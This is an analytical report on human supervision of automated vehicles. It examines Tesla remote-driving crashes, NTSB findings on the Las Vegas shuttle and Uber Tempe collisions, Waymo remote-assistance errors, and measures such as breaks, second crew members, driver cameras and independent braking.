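Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff may drive the cars. Its letter to Markey describes this as a last resort in rare cases. The remote driver can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. Tesla allows remote driving because a car stuck in a bad position would otherwise have to wait for somebody to come and move it. Like Waymo's agents, the staff respond to a queue of requests and do not connect to cars at will.

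By October 2026, Tesla had reported five collisions involving vehicles under remote control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

| Date and place | What the remote driver hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
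| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV, while passing between it and a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

Motorhead's count was still five in November. He found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, as expected, since neither company allows it. Waymo does have a tool for remotely moving a stranded car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

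In at least four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue, and the person who came to help drove it into something. The stationary car was probably blocking someone's way, but it was not about to crash. None of the five involved a supervisor missing the automation's error.

In the first two crashes, a monitor was also on board and had asked for help. The descriptions do not mention the monitor trying to stop the remote driver. A monitor who has just handed a problem to a colleague may feel that the colleague is now responsible. The fence crash caused a minor injury, probably to the monitor, since the car had no passengers.

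A remote driver may not see a kerb or a stump near the car, and the video arrives late. Tesla has not disclosed how long its delay is. With Motional's round-trip delay of 0.38 seconds, a car at 10 mph would travel another 1.7 metres before the remote driver's braking could take effect, in addition to the distance it covers while the person reacts. The last three crashes happened at 2 mph or less and did little damage. Tesla may have become more careful, or the cars may have been in tighter spaces.

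Tesla's letter, dated March 26, 2026, did not address Markey's question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part. The crashes into the fence and the barricade had already happened, but Tesla's descriptions of them were still secret. The forms for those two crashes do not list a remote driver either. All five forms list the automation as engaged, so an analyst who relied on that field would blame the software for a person's actions.

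Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote driving ends in a collision, because they include only crashes. For the same reason, every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks. Tesla has not disclosed how many times its staff have driven cars remotely. Five collisions would be a rate of 10 percent if they had done so 50 times, but 0.1 percent if they had done so 5,000 times.

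Even one collision per thousand remote drives could be too many for a shuttle service, where badly parked vehicles are a daily problem. If ten shuttles each needed a remote driver twice an hour over a ten-hour day, there would be 200 remote drives a day and a collision every five days on average, possibly with passengers standing in the cabin.

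## Crash investigations

Tesla's descriptions of its robotaxi crashes include almost no information about what the supervisor did. Investigators can often reconstruct a supervisor's actions from video, sensor logs and interviews, sometimes to a fraction of a second, and so identify the step where an intervention failed.

Crash investigations cannot measure how often supervisors fail to intervene in time, because they cover only cases in which something went wrong. An NTSB official said in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision Between Self-Driving Shuttle and Commercial* (2019) that the agency "would normally not investigate a minor collision" like the one in Las Vegas. It investigated that one only because the vehicle was highly automated. Nobody investigates cases in which an attendant presses the stop button in time. The Las Vegas collision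 happened on the first day the shuttle carried passengers, and the service then ran for a year, for a total of 1,515 hours. One collision in a day and one in 1,515 hours are very different rates, and neither is the probability that an attendant will fail to intervene when needed.

### Las Vegas, November 2017

On November 8, 2017, a Navya shuttle with seven passengers and an attendant turned into a street where a delivery truck was reversing into an alley. The NTSB reconstructed the next half-minute from the shuttle's cameras, Navya's incident report and interviews.

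| Moment | The shuttle | The attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 45 m away | Detects the truck and tracks it from then on | Sees the truck backing up as the shuttle moves along the street |
| 30 m | Begins to slow | Feels the shuttle slowing |
| 3.1 m | Is moving at about half a mile per hour | Presses an emergency stop button |
| About 3 m | Stands still, as programmed | Waves at the truck driver and hits the window with his palm |
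| 11 seconds later | The truck's front tyre hits it | Still has no controller in his hand |

The automation worked as Navya had designed it. It detected the truck, slowed down and stopped 3 metres short, but it had no programmed response to an obstacle that kept approaching.

The attendant noticed and understood the danger. He pressed the stop button as a precaution, but the shuttle was about 10 centimetres from where it would have stopped anyway, so this had almost no benefit. It may even have made an escape harder, because he would presumably have had to release the emergency brakes before backing away.

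The supervisor needed the handheld controller, which could sound the horn and move the shuttle, but it was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had thought about switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. Keolis, which ran the service, confirmed that this was its policy.

The attendant had more than 11 seconds, counting from when the shuttle began to slow. Slowing steadily to a stop over 27 metres takes about 8 seconds from the shuttle's permitted maximum of 25 km/h, and longer from lower speeds, so at least 19 seconds passed between the first braking and the impact. But the shuttle was operating correctly for most of that time, and the attendant would have had little reason to fetch a controller.

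The truck driver had also seen the shuttle, knew it was automated, and assumed it would stop at a reasonable distance. He then looked to the other side, waited for a pedestrian in the alley to move, and turned back to the right as his truck hit the shuttle. A horn might have alerted him while he was looking away and could not see anyone waving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver reversing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. The contributing factor was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Keolis then required attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available.

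Keolis had told federal regulators before the trial that trained drivers would be positioned where they could take control if necessary. From that position, drivers could use the stop buttons but could not readily use the controller. Regulators could not have learned this from the application, so an operator's safety case should list each control and its location during the trip.

### Tempe, March 2018

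The crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the clearest documented case of a supervisor missing a silent failure. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software and the safety driver did.

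| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; classed as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; expected to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Changes between "vehicle" and "other"; expected to stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
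| 2.6 | Classed as a bicycle; expected to stay still, then to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and withholds braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

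The driver first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

#### Why the software did not brake

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never recognized that she was crossing. It predicted where an object would go from the object's past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her past positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

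Even if the software had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, that might not have been enough. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by continuously tracking someone it had recognised as a pedestrian, and it never recognised her as one.

By the time the software predicted a collision, preventing it would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If braking within the limit could not prevent the crash after that second, the software would only slow the car gently and sound an alert, and would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

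This design left the driver to handle the most urgent cases but did not warn her when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The shortest average takeover time in any study Zhang and colleagues pooled was 0.69 seconds, so the alert was useless as a takeover request.

#### How much time an attentive driver had

The driver could have seen the woman. Film from the car's cameras shows her only in the last two seconds before the crash, but investigators who went there at night found that people could see much better than the film suggests. Nothing blocked the view from the moment the radar detected her. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a person in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer knew where to look, however, and an unsuspecting driver might have noticed the woman much later.

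The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The car came out of a bend onto the straight 3.9 seconds before the impact, with 74 metres to go. The lower figure allows for the bend, because drivers usually look along the road in a bend and might not have scanned where she was walking.

From there, the NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. This is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. At 20 metres per second, with the 0.92 g of braking that police measured, the car needed about 22 metres to stop. That leaves

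(74 − 22) / 20 ≈ 2.6 seconds

to notice the woman and get the brakes fully on.

If takeover times followed the log-normal distribution used earlier, about 47 percent would be longer than 2.6 seconds, so an attentive driver could have failed to stop in time. The woman might still have survived. She was walking from left to right, and the damage was slightly to the right of the middle of the car, so at a normal walking pace she might have got clear if the car had been delayed by less than a second. Braking late or steering would also have helped, so the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force seems reasonable.

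The safety driver had about one second to react. She had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Nothing bad happened that time, which may have made another long glance seem safe.

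The operator's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. The phone was out of the cabin camera's view, so the NTSB inferred what she was looking at from her gaze, the streaming records and a video of her putting the phone, before the drive, in the place where she later looked.

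The supervisor responded quickly when something caught her attention. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car announced that it was switching to manual control, and she took over within 3 seconds. In the final second before the crash, she turned the wheel, about a second after looking up. She could have intervened in time if she had noticed the hazard slightly earlier, but nothing in the car compensated for her inattention.

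### The safeguards Uber had removed or left unused

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and both switched off whenever Uber's software drove. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and simulated sensors that worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy on a test track.

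Until autumn 2017, Uber had two employees in each car. One watched the road while the other followed the software on a laptop and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave the driver a simpler tablet for recording events and removed the second person, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

The second person's main job was to work on the laptop, so they might have missed the woman too. They would probably have helped more just by being there, because a driver is much less likely to stream a show for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat. Working alone also gave the driver more to do, because she had to look away from the road to record an event, although she was not doing this when the crash happened.

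Cameras in the car could have replaced some of that social pressure, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings. It told investigators that it checked them mainly after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of the driver in the Tempe crash. She had never been disciplined, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

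Checking would have taken little work. If a supervisor had looked at ten random moments from the part of her final trip when the car was moving, the chance of finding her looking down at least once would have been

1 − 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

One such glance could be innocent, but three or four out of ten would have been a reason to watch the rest. This assumes her earlier trips were similar, which is unknown because nobody seems to have reviewed them.

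Uber had good reason to expect the failure that killed the woman. Its drivers often saw people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company used motorised dummies to train them for this. However, it had not prepared its software for the same hazard. The driver was the main safeguard against the error, and Uber did little to check whether that safeguard was working.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car.

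The board calls the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This explanation fits the laboratory evidence, but one driver's behaviour cannot prove it. Someone who sets up a show before leaving the garage might do the same in an ordinary car. Phone use by 18 other drivers makes it less likely that she was simply a bad hire, although some of them may have looked at their phones for only a few seconds.

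### The moral crumple zone

Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

This outcome looks like what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator is the person nearest to the accident and the easiest to imagine acting differently, but may have had little control over the system's behavior. Her earlier examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

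Several facts about the Tempe crash support her argument. The driver did not choose to delay the braking, switch off Volvo's system, test without an alert or work alone. Uber could have prevented the death by making any one of several decisions differently, but only the driver was convicted.

The Uber operator was on her phone, which she knew Uber prohibited, and her job was to watch the road. Unlike the attendant in Las Vegas, she had a working brake pedal and a steering wheel. Although she had little control over the automation, she could choose where to look.

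This reply is a strong argument about her responsibility but a much weaker one that the company's arrangements were sound. Suppose Uber had replaced her with an average driver from its fleet. If hardly any other drivers used a phone, the risk would have dropped sharply, and her conduct would explain most of the crash. If a third of them did, replacing her would have changed little. The 18 violations don't show how common phone use was, because Uber mostly checked on drivers when somebody complained.

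Assigning blame is also separate from preventing crashes. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A court can reasonably punish a driver for watching a show, and an engineer can treat the same behaviour as a predictable failure of the supervision system. Problems arise when a conviction or dismissal takes the place of fixing that system. After Uber dismissed nine drivers for using their phones, their replacements did the same monotonous task and were about as unlikely to be checked.

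Elish's idea fits the Las Vegas crash better, though the consequences there were mild. The NTSB listed as a contributing factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. But he had followed company policy, and the company had decided where he should keep the controller. Someone who read only the finding could conclude that the attendant had made a mistake.

### Columbus, Tokyo and Whitby

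The other shuttle incidents have left much thinner public records than Tempe. They are still useful because the attendants had different tasks.

In February 2020, an automated shuttle in Columbus made a needless hard stop, and a passenger slipped to the floor. The attendant had no time to act, and the stop buttons could only have made the shuttle stop harder. Counting this as a missed intervention would be mathematically correct but unfair to the attendant, because even a perfect supervisor could not have prevented it.

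The Columbus incident also shows why Uber wanted to suppress sudden braking. Braking for every suspected hazard will injure passengers, but a vehicle that waits to be sure will sometimes hit someone. Uber resolved this conflict by relying on the driver to intervene, without checking whether she was ready. A shuttle maker could be tempted to do the same after a similar incident.

On August 26, 2021, a Toyota e-Palette shuttle with staff on board hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, at a crossing in the Paralympic village in Tokyo. His injuries kept him out of his competition. Toyota's president said the shuttle had stopped at a junction and an operator was using a joystick to turn it at 1 or 2 km/h. The company later said that the shuttle's automatic brake and the operator's emergency brake had both activated, but that the shuttle hit him before it had fully stopped.

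At 2 km/h, a shuttle whose operator reacts in one second needs about 60 centimetres to stop. A person walking at a normal pace covers more than twice that distance in the same second, so the time available to react depended mostly on the pedestrian's speed. The decision to move off therefore mattered more than the reaction afterwards. An operator may expect a pedestrian to see the shuttle and wait, which is unsafe to assume anywhere, especially at a Paralympic village.

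On December 16, 2021, an Olli shuttle made by Local Motors left the road in Whitby, Ontario, and hit a tree, critically injuring the attendant, who was alone on board. Durham Regional Police found that the shuttle had been in manual mode, although early news coverage had described it as self-driving.

The software was not driving at Whitby, so the crash does not count as a missed automation failure. It is still relevant to whether a shuttle with an attendant is safe, because attendants regularly drive manually, without a normal driver's seat and, on some shuttles, with the option of switching off obstacle detection. A service that counted only automation failures would leave out crashes like this one.

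### A wrong answer in Austin

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was loading children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

The car then sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Before anyone answered, another car passed the bus. The NTSB found in its preliminary investigation that an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and that the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

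The automation worked well at first. It stopped the car, flagged its uncertainty and sent the remote agent a relevant question. The agent did not have to notice the problem unaided and had no deadline, since the car could have stayed where it was. But the agent misunderstood the scene, which remote agents are supposed to understand better than the software does.

The other car may have misled the agent. Drivers usually do not pass a bus with its stop arms out, so seeing one do so makes it more likely that the signals are off. The agent may also have had a poor view. Neither explanation is an official finding, and the investigation was still open on April 20, 2026, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

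The agent's wrong "No" sent a car past a bus that children were boarding, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have made the passenger wait a little longer. If wrongly passing the bus is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, an agent should answer "No" only when at least 99.9 percent sure. A company that monitored quality by counting correct answers would treat both errors as equal.

Senator Markey's office cites the case to dispute the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can reject advice that conflicts with what it has detected, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. But in this case it asked for advice because it could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had no firm basis for rejecting the answer. For such questions, the vehicle needs another safeguard, such as confirmation from a second person or a rule that it waits until the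 bus moves.

Remote assistance does not explain all of Waymo's illegal school bus passes. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials reported at least 19 cases that school year of its vehicles illegally passing school buses. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a later case, from March 25, 2026. One agent's wrong answer cannot show how many of these passes involved a person.

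Eleven days after the January case in Austin, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an agent in Novi called the emergency number after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent's reported involvement began too late to prevent the collision, which is the usual limit of remote assistance.

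### Which step failed

The six main cases failed at different points in the chain from noticing a problem to stopping the vehicle.

| Case | What the automation did | Time for a person to act | Where the intervention failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Stopped correctly, then stayed in the truck's path | At least 11 seconds | Reaching the right control |
| Tempe, 2018 | Misjudged a pedestrian and withheld braking | About 2 to 4 seconds | Noticing |
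| Columbus, 2020 | Braked hard without need | Practically none | No useful intervention existed |
| Tokyo, 2021 | Had stopped; braked too late after an operator moved off | No deadline before moving off | Probably deciding that it was safe to go |
| Whitby, 2021 | Was not driving | Not established | Manual driving |
| Austin, 2026 | Stopped and asked for help | No deadline | Understanding the scene |

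Of the six cases, only Tempe was a clear case of a supervisor missing a silent failure that an attentive person could have corrected. The best-known shuttle incidents therefore provide very little direct evidence about how well attendants catch the software's dangerous errors. The six cases also do not show that such misses are rare, because they became known for different reasons and are not a representative sample.

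Three of the six cases began with a vehicle that had stopped safely. In Las Vegas, the attendant needed to move the vehicle but could not. In Tokyo and Austin, a person got the vehicle moving again too soon. Training attendants to press the stop button faster would not have prevented the harm in Las Vegas or Columbus. Nor would such training help when a remote agent gives a wrong answer, because the agent has no reason to press a stop button.

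## Measures to keep supervisors effective

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, and after the Las Vegas crash, Keolis told attendants to keep the controller at hand. Both changes make sense, but neither company seems to have published evidence that its supervisors caught more failures afterward. Companies have adopted many such measures and researchers have tried some on volunteers, but hardly anyone has measured their effect on supervisors at work.

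Some measures are meant to make the person watch better. Others change the vehicle so that the person has more time or matters less.

### Breaks and shorter spells

A break helps a supervisor who is tired or has watched for too long. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) sets a baseline of 15 minutes off for every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for route difficulty, software maturity and how rested the driver is.

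In the laboratory, most of the vigilance decrement came within 35 minutes, so a safety driver on the two-hour schedule may spend more than 80 minutes of each spell supervising after most of the decline has happened. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites studies in which people with nothing else to do showed signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving.

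Shorter spells of supervision require relief staff. Three attendants could cover two shuttles, each watching for 40 minutes and resting for 20, but this would raise the wage bill by half. Each swap also puts someone in charge who has not been following the traffic.

Evidence from supervisors at work is only indirect. The Linköping attendants' sleepiness seemed to wear off during their compulsory break, but no group worked without a break for comparison. Breaks also cannot make up for lost sleep. NASA found that people supervising a self-driving car felt sleepier and reacted more slowly than when they drove it themselves, and the effect was stronger the less they had slept.

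### A second person on board

Automated vehicle trials in the UK typically involve two staff, according to *Remote operation of CAVs*, a summary report by the British transport research company TRL. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing, so that one can concentrate on safety while the other helps monitor the systems and surroundings.

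Favarò, Hutchings and colleagues (2022) report in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that Waymo's experience with pairs was mixed. The second person sits beside the driver and cannot see the driver's face clearly. Colleagues were reluctant to report each other's fatigue, took pride in not looking tired, and timed their extra breaks to suit their partner. Drivers also tended to assume they were fine until the other person said otherwise.

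These observations are about spotting fatigue, but relying on a partner could also affect how well a pair catches the software's errors. Suppose a driver misses 20 percent of failures when alone, but relaxes when a colleague is present and misses 40 percent. If the colleague catches half of those, the pair still misses 20 percent, and the company pays a second salary without catching more failures. Companies should therefore measure how many failures their pairs catch instead of assuming that two people catch more than one.

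The consortium's advice on timing is also questionable. It recommends pairs for early testing, when frequent failures help keep a driver alert. In Koopman and Osyk's model, the second person would be more useful later, when failures are rare. The consortium acknowledges that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as the software matures. Favarò and colleagues likewise caution against assuming that test drivers of late-stage prototypes need less specialised training.

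### Cameras that watch the supervisor

A camera can track where a supervisor is looking and how long their eyes stay closed. The consortium recommends monitoring supervisors this way, with either real-time warnings or regular reviews of the recordings. Uber was recording its supervisors before the Tempe crash but seldom reviewed the recordings.

The most informative test took place near Gothenburg, where reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but 28 percent of them still hit the obstacle. A driver-facing camera could well have stopped the Tempe driver from looking down for so long, but it cannot detect that a driver is looking at an obstacle and wrongly expecting the car to brake.

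False alarms are a further problem because supervisors are rarely very drowsy. Suppose an attendant is drowsy in 1 percent of all minutes, and the system detects 90 percent of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the others. The share of alarms that are correct is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15 percent.

The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) warns that false alarms can annoy drivers and make them less likely to heed later warnings. On shuttles, the attendant's face will also often be out of the camera's view when they stand and turn to passengers.

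### Small tasks, planted failures and practice

Occasional easy questions more than halved misses in Mishler and Chen's laboratory experiment, but only when the questions were not about the road. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested a related idea, a conversational agent that could start a short dialogue, in a real car that drove itself at up to 50 km/h. Participants acted as Level 3 drivers while a safety driver supervised the car. The study is therefore about staying alert enough to respond to a takeover request, which is easier than noticing a silent failure.

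The consortium wants people in test vehicles to talk only about operating the vehicle safely. A compromise is to prompt supervisors only on quiet stretches of road, not at junctions.

Deliberately planting failures addresses their rarity more directly. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, so screeners see threats more often and managers can count how many they miss. On a shuttle, planting a failure would mean letting the vehicle drive toward something without braking. The consortium says test organisations should inject faults only on closed courses.

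Remote monitors could be tested more safely. An operator could replace one vehicle's live picture with a recording in which the vehicle fails to brake, and block the monitor's stop command from reaching the real vehicle. With one planted failure per shift, the operator would need 29 shifts without a miss to claim that a monitor misses fewer than 10 percent of such failures, whereas waiting for real ones would take about 280 days. The test would overestimate how well monitors perform, because planting failures makes them less rare. The real vehicle is also unwatched while the recording plays, and experienced monitors may learn to recognise the recordings.

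The consortium recommends periodic refresher training for on-board supervisors on a closed course, including injected faults and evasive manoeuvres, because drivers rarely use these skills on the road. This should help them use the controls faster, but it may help less with noticing failures, since trainees know that one is coming. In Gothenburg, experiencing a lane drift did not reliably prepare drivers for an obstacle 15 minutes later, so training should at least include many different kinds of failure.

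### Waymo's fatigue programme

Waymo combined many of these measures in the programme that Favarò and colleagues describe. Its origins go back to 2012 and 2013, when Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, let employees who had not worked on the system try an early version that controlled the car within its lane on freeways. They received two hours of training and knew that Google was monitoring them, but some fell asleep for extended periods and others used their personal devices. By the end, every participant had shown clear instances of inattention.

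Waymo found incautious behaviour in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, but in only 11 percent of those shorter than 15 minutes. Favarò and colleagues describe long sessions as six times more likely to contain such behaviour, but part of the difference arises simply because a longer session has more time in which something can happen. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the rate of lapses never changed, the share after an hour would be

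1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 50 percent.

The figures are therefore compatible with attention getting worse over time, but by much less than a factor of six.

This experience helped persuade Waymo to aim for a Level 4 system that does not rely on a driver. The company still needed safety drivers while testing it. Its framework for managing their fatigue has five parts, with 20 countermeasures used before, during and after driving.

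| Part | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Education | Fatigue training from the start; new drivers work in pairs before working alone; retraining for those who are often tired |
| Self-reporting | Regular ratings on a nine-point sleepiness scale; several ways to raise concerns |
| Live monitoring | A camera system that can alert the driver by sound, seat vibration and light; people who check the video remotely |
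| Engagement | Small tasks when the driver has had little to do; a second alert if the driver may not have noticed a switch to manual |
| Scheduling | Start times that move later rather than earlier; extra breaks; off-road work for tired drivers |

A driver who reports a sleepiness level of 6 or higher should consider taking a break and then fill in the survey again. Waymo recommends that employers not use these ratings to judge performance, because doing so would give drivers a reason to claim they were alert when they were not.

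When the camera system suspects drowsiness, several people rate the video independently on a five-level scale. They also sample video from other drivers without knowing which feeds the system has flagged. If one rater sees severe fatigue during a routine check, a manager should act immediately while others verify the rating. The manager can suggest a break or have someone collect the driver and the car.

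Closing the eyes for two seconds or more is one sign of the second-highest drowsiness level, "very drowsy". In two seconds, a shuttle at 12 mph covers about 11 of the 15 metres available in the tail-lift example. Monitoring therefore has to detect earlier signs, such as eye rubbing or restless movement, which are harder to interpret.

The small tasks begin only when the driver has gone some time or distance without interacting with the car. A driver might have to press a steering-wheel button to answer a question about driving conditions. Failing a task can trigger another, and failing again can lead staff to contact the driver, watch the video or have the car pulled over. Drivers may ignore any task when the road needs their attention, so a missed task does not prove inattention. Favarò and colleagues note that the tasks recur because they improve alertness only briefly.

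The second alert is for drivers who take over by accident. A driver who hits a pothole might tap the accelerator, which switches the car to manual, and miss the first alert. Without the second alert, the driver wouldn't know the car was in manual, and nobody would be driving it.

The framework is detailed, but Favarò and colleagues do not report whether fatigue, missed failures or crashes fell after Waymo introduced it. They acknowledge that several of the methods need more research to validate them for this kind of work. No later evaluation seems to have been published. The framework also deals mainly with fatigue, so a rested driver who trusts the car too much could pass every check.

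A small shuttle operator could cheaply copy the sleepiness ratings, flexible breaks and alternative work, but employing several people to rate video would make little sense for an operator with three shuttles.

### Changing the vehicle

Keeping the controls in the attendant's hand can save the time it takes to fetch them. At 18 km/h, cutting the takeover time from ten seconds to two means the vehicle travels 40 metres less before the attendant takes over. An attendant holding a controller has only one hand free to hold a rail or steady a passenger, and may press a button by accident. A small stop button on a lanyard would leave both hands free, but a wireless one would need a reliable link and a charged battery.

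Lowering the speed gives even an inattentive attendant more time to intervene, as the tail-lift example showed. Slowing from 12 to 7 mph also cuts the energy of an impact by about two-thirds. But a 3 km trip without stops would take 16 minutes instead of 9, and impatient drivers already cut in front of slow shuttles. Slowing down only near loading bays and crossings would keep much of the benefit.

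When the software detects signs of trouble, an earlier alert gives the supervisor more time to intervene. In the Tempe crash, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian for several seconds before it sounded an alert. An alert at the first reclassification would have given the driver a reasonable chance of avoiding the crash. But software may often reclassify harmless objects too, so such alerts could be frequent and mostly false.

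The software cannot alert an attendant to an obstacle it has missed entirely. A display could instead show where the shuttle next plans to stop. At 12 mph, an attendant who saw on the display 40 metres before the tail-lift that no stop was planned would have nearly 4 seconds more to intervene than one who waited to see whether the shuttle slowed at 20 metres. But the attendant would have to check the display, which takes attention from the road, and notice that a stop was missing. Alerts can also reassure people too much, as the amber border did in the remote-monitoring experiment.

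An independent collision-avoidance system brakes even if nobody notices the failure, as Volvo's own system probably would have done in Tempe. A shuttle would benefit most from a system whose sensors and software differ from those used for driving, so that both are less likely to miss the same object. The two systems also must not interfere with each other.

Suppose the driving software has one dangerous failure per 1,000 km, the independent system misses 15 percent of them, and the supervisor misses 20 percent of the rest. Then

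(1 / 1,000) × 0.15 × 0.2 = 1 uncorrected failure per 33,000 km,

compared with one per 5,000 km without the independent system. The improvement will probably be smaller, because the failures left over are likely to be the ones that are hard to see. If the supervisor misses half of those, the figure is one per 13,000 km.

A minimal risk manoeuvre should begin as soon as the vehicle detects that it cannot continue safely, and the supervisor should be able to change it afterwards. Uber's software did the opposite in Tempe. The Clausthal van stops first and then calls a person, but the researchers tried it only off public roads. Stopping also has risks, because passengers may fall and the vehicle may stop in front of an ambulance or, as in Las Vegas, in the path of a reversing truck.

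Engineers can test independent braking and automatic stops thousands of times on a closed course without anyone having to stay alert for months. By contrast, measures aimed at the supervisor take years in service to evaluate because failures are rare. However, closed-course tests cover only the failures that engineers have thought of.

### What the rules expect of the supervisor

Rules for test crews generally rely on a person to catch silent failures. SAE International revised its J3018 guidance in 2020 to incorporate the consortium's practice. The guidance covers in-vehicle drivers who oversee prototypes at Levels 3 to 5, and the 2020 edition was still listed as active in June 2026.

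The British standards body BSI has a similar guide, PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*. It covers selection, refresher training, passengers' welfare and unexpected vehicle behaviour. It also covers vehicles with unconventional controls, which makes it more relevant to shuttles. The safety operator may be outside the vehicle, but the guide does not cover operators who are out of sight of it.

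BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), known as PAS 1881, sets requirements for a trial's safety case. It applies when someone inside the vehicle monitors continuously and can intervene immediately. The trial organisation must show that it can rely on the override controls as a safeguard, which would be hard for a shuttle with its controller in a closed compartment. Britain's *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling* states that failure to follow it may be relevant to liability in court, but compliance does not guarantee immunity.

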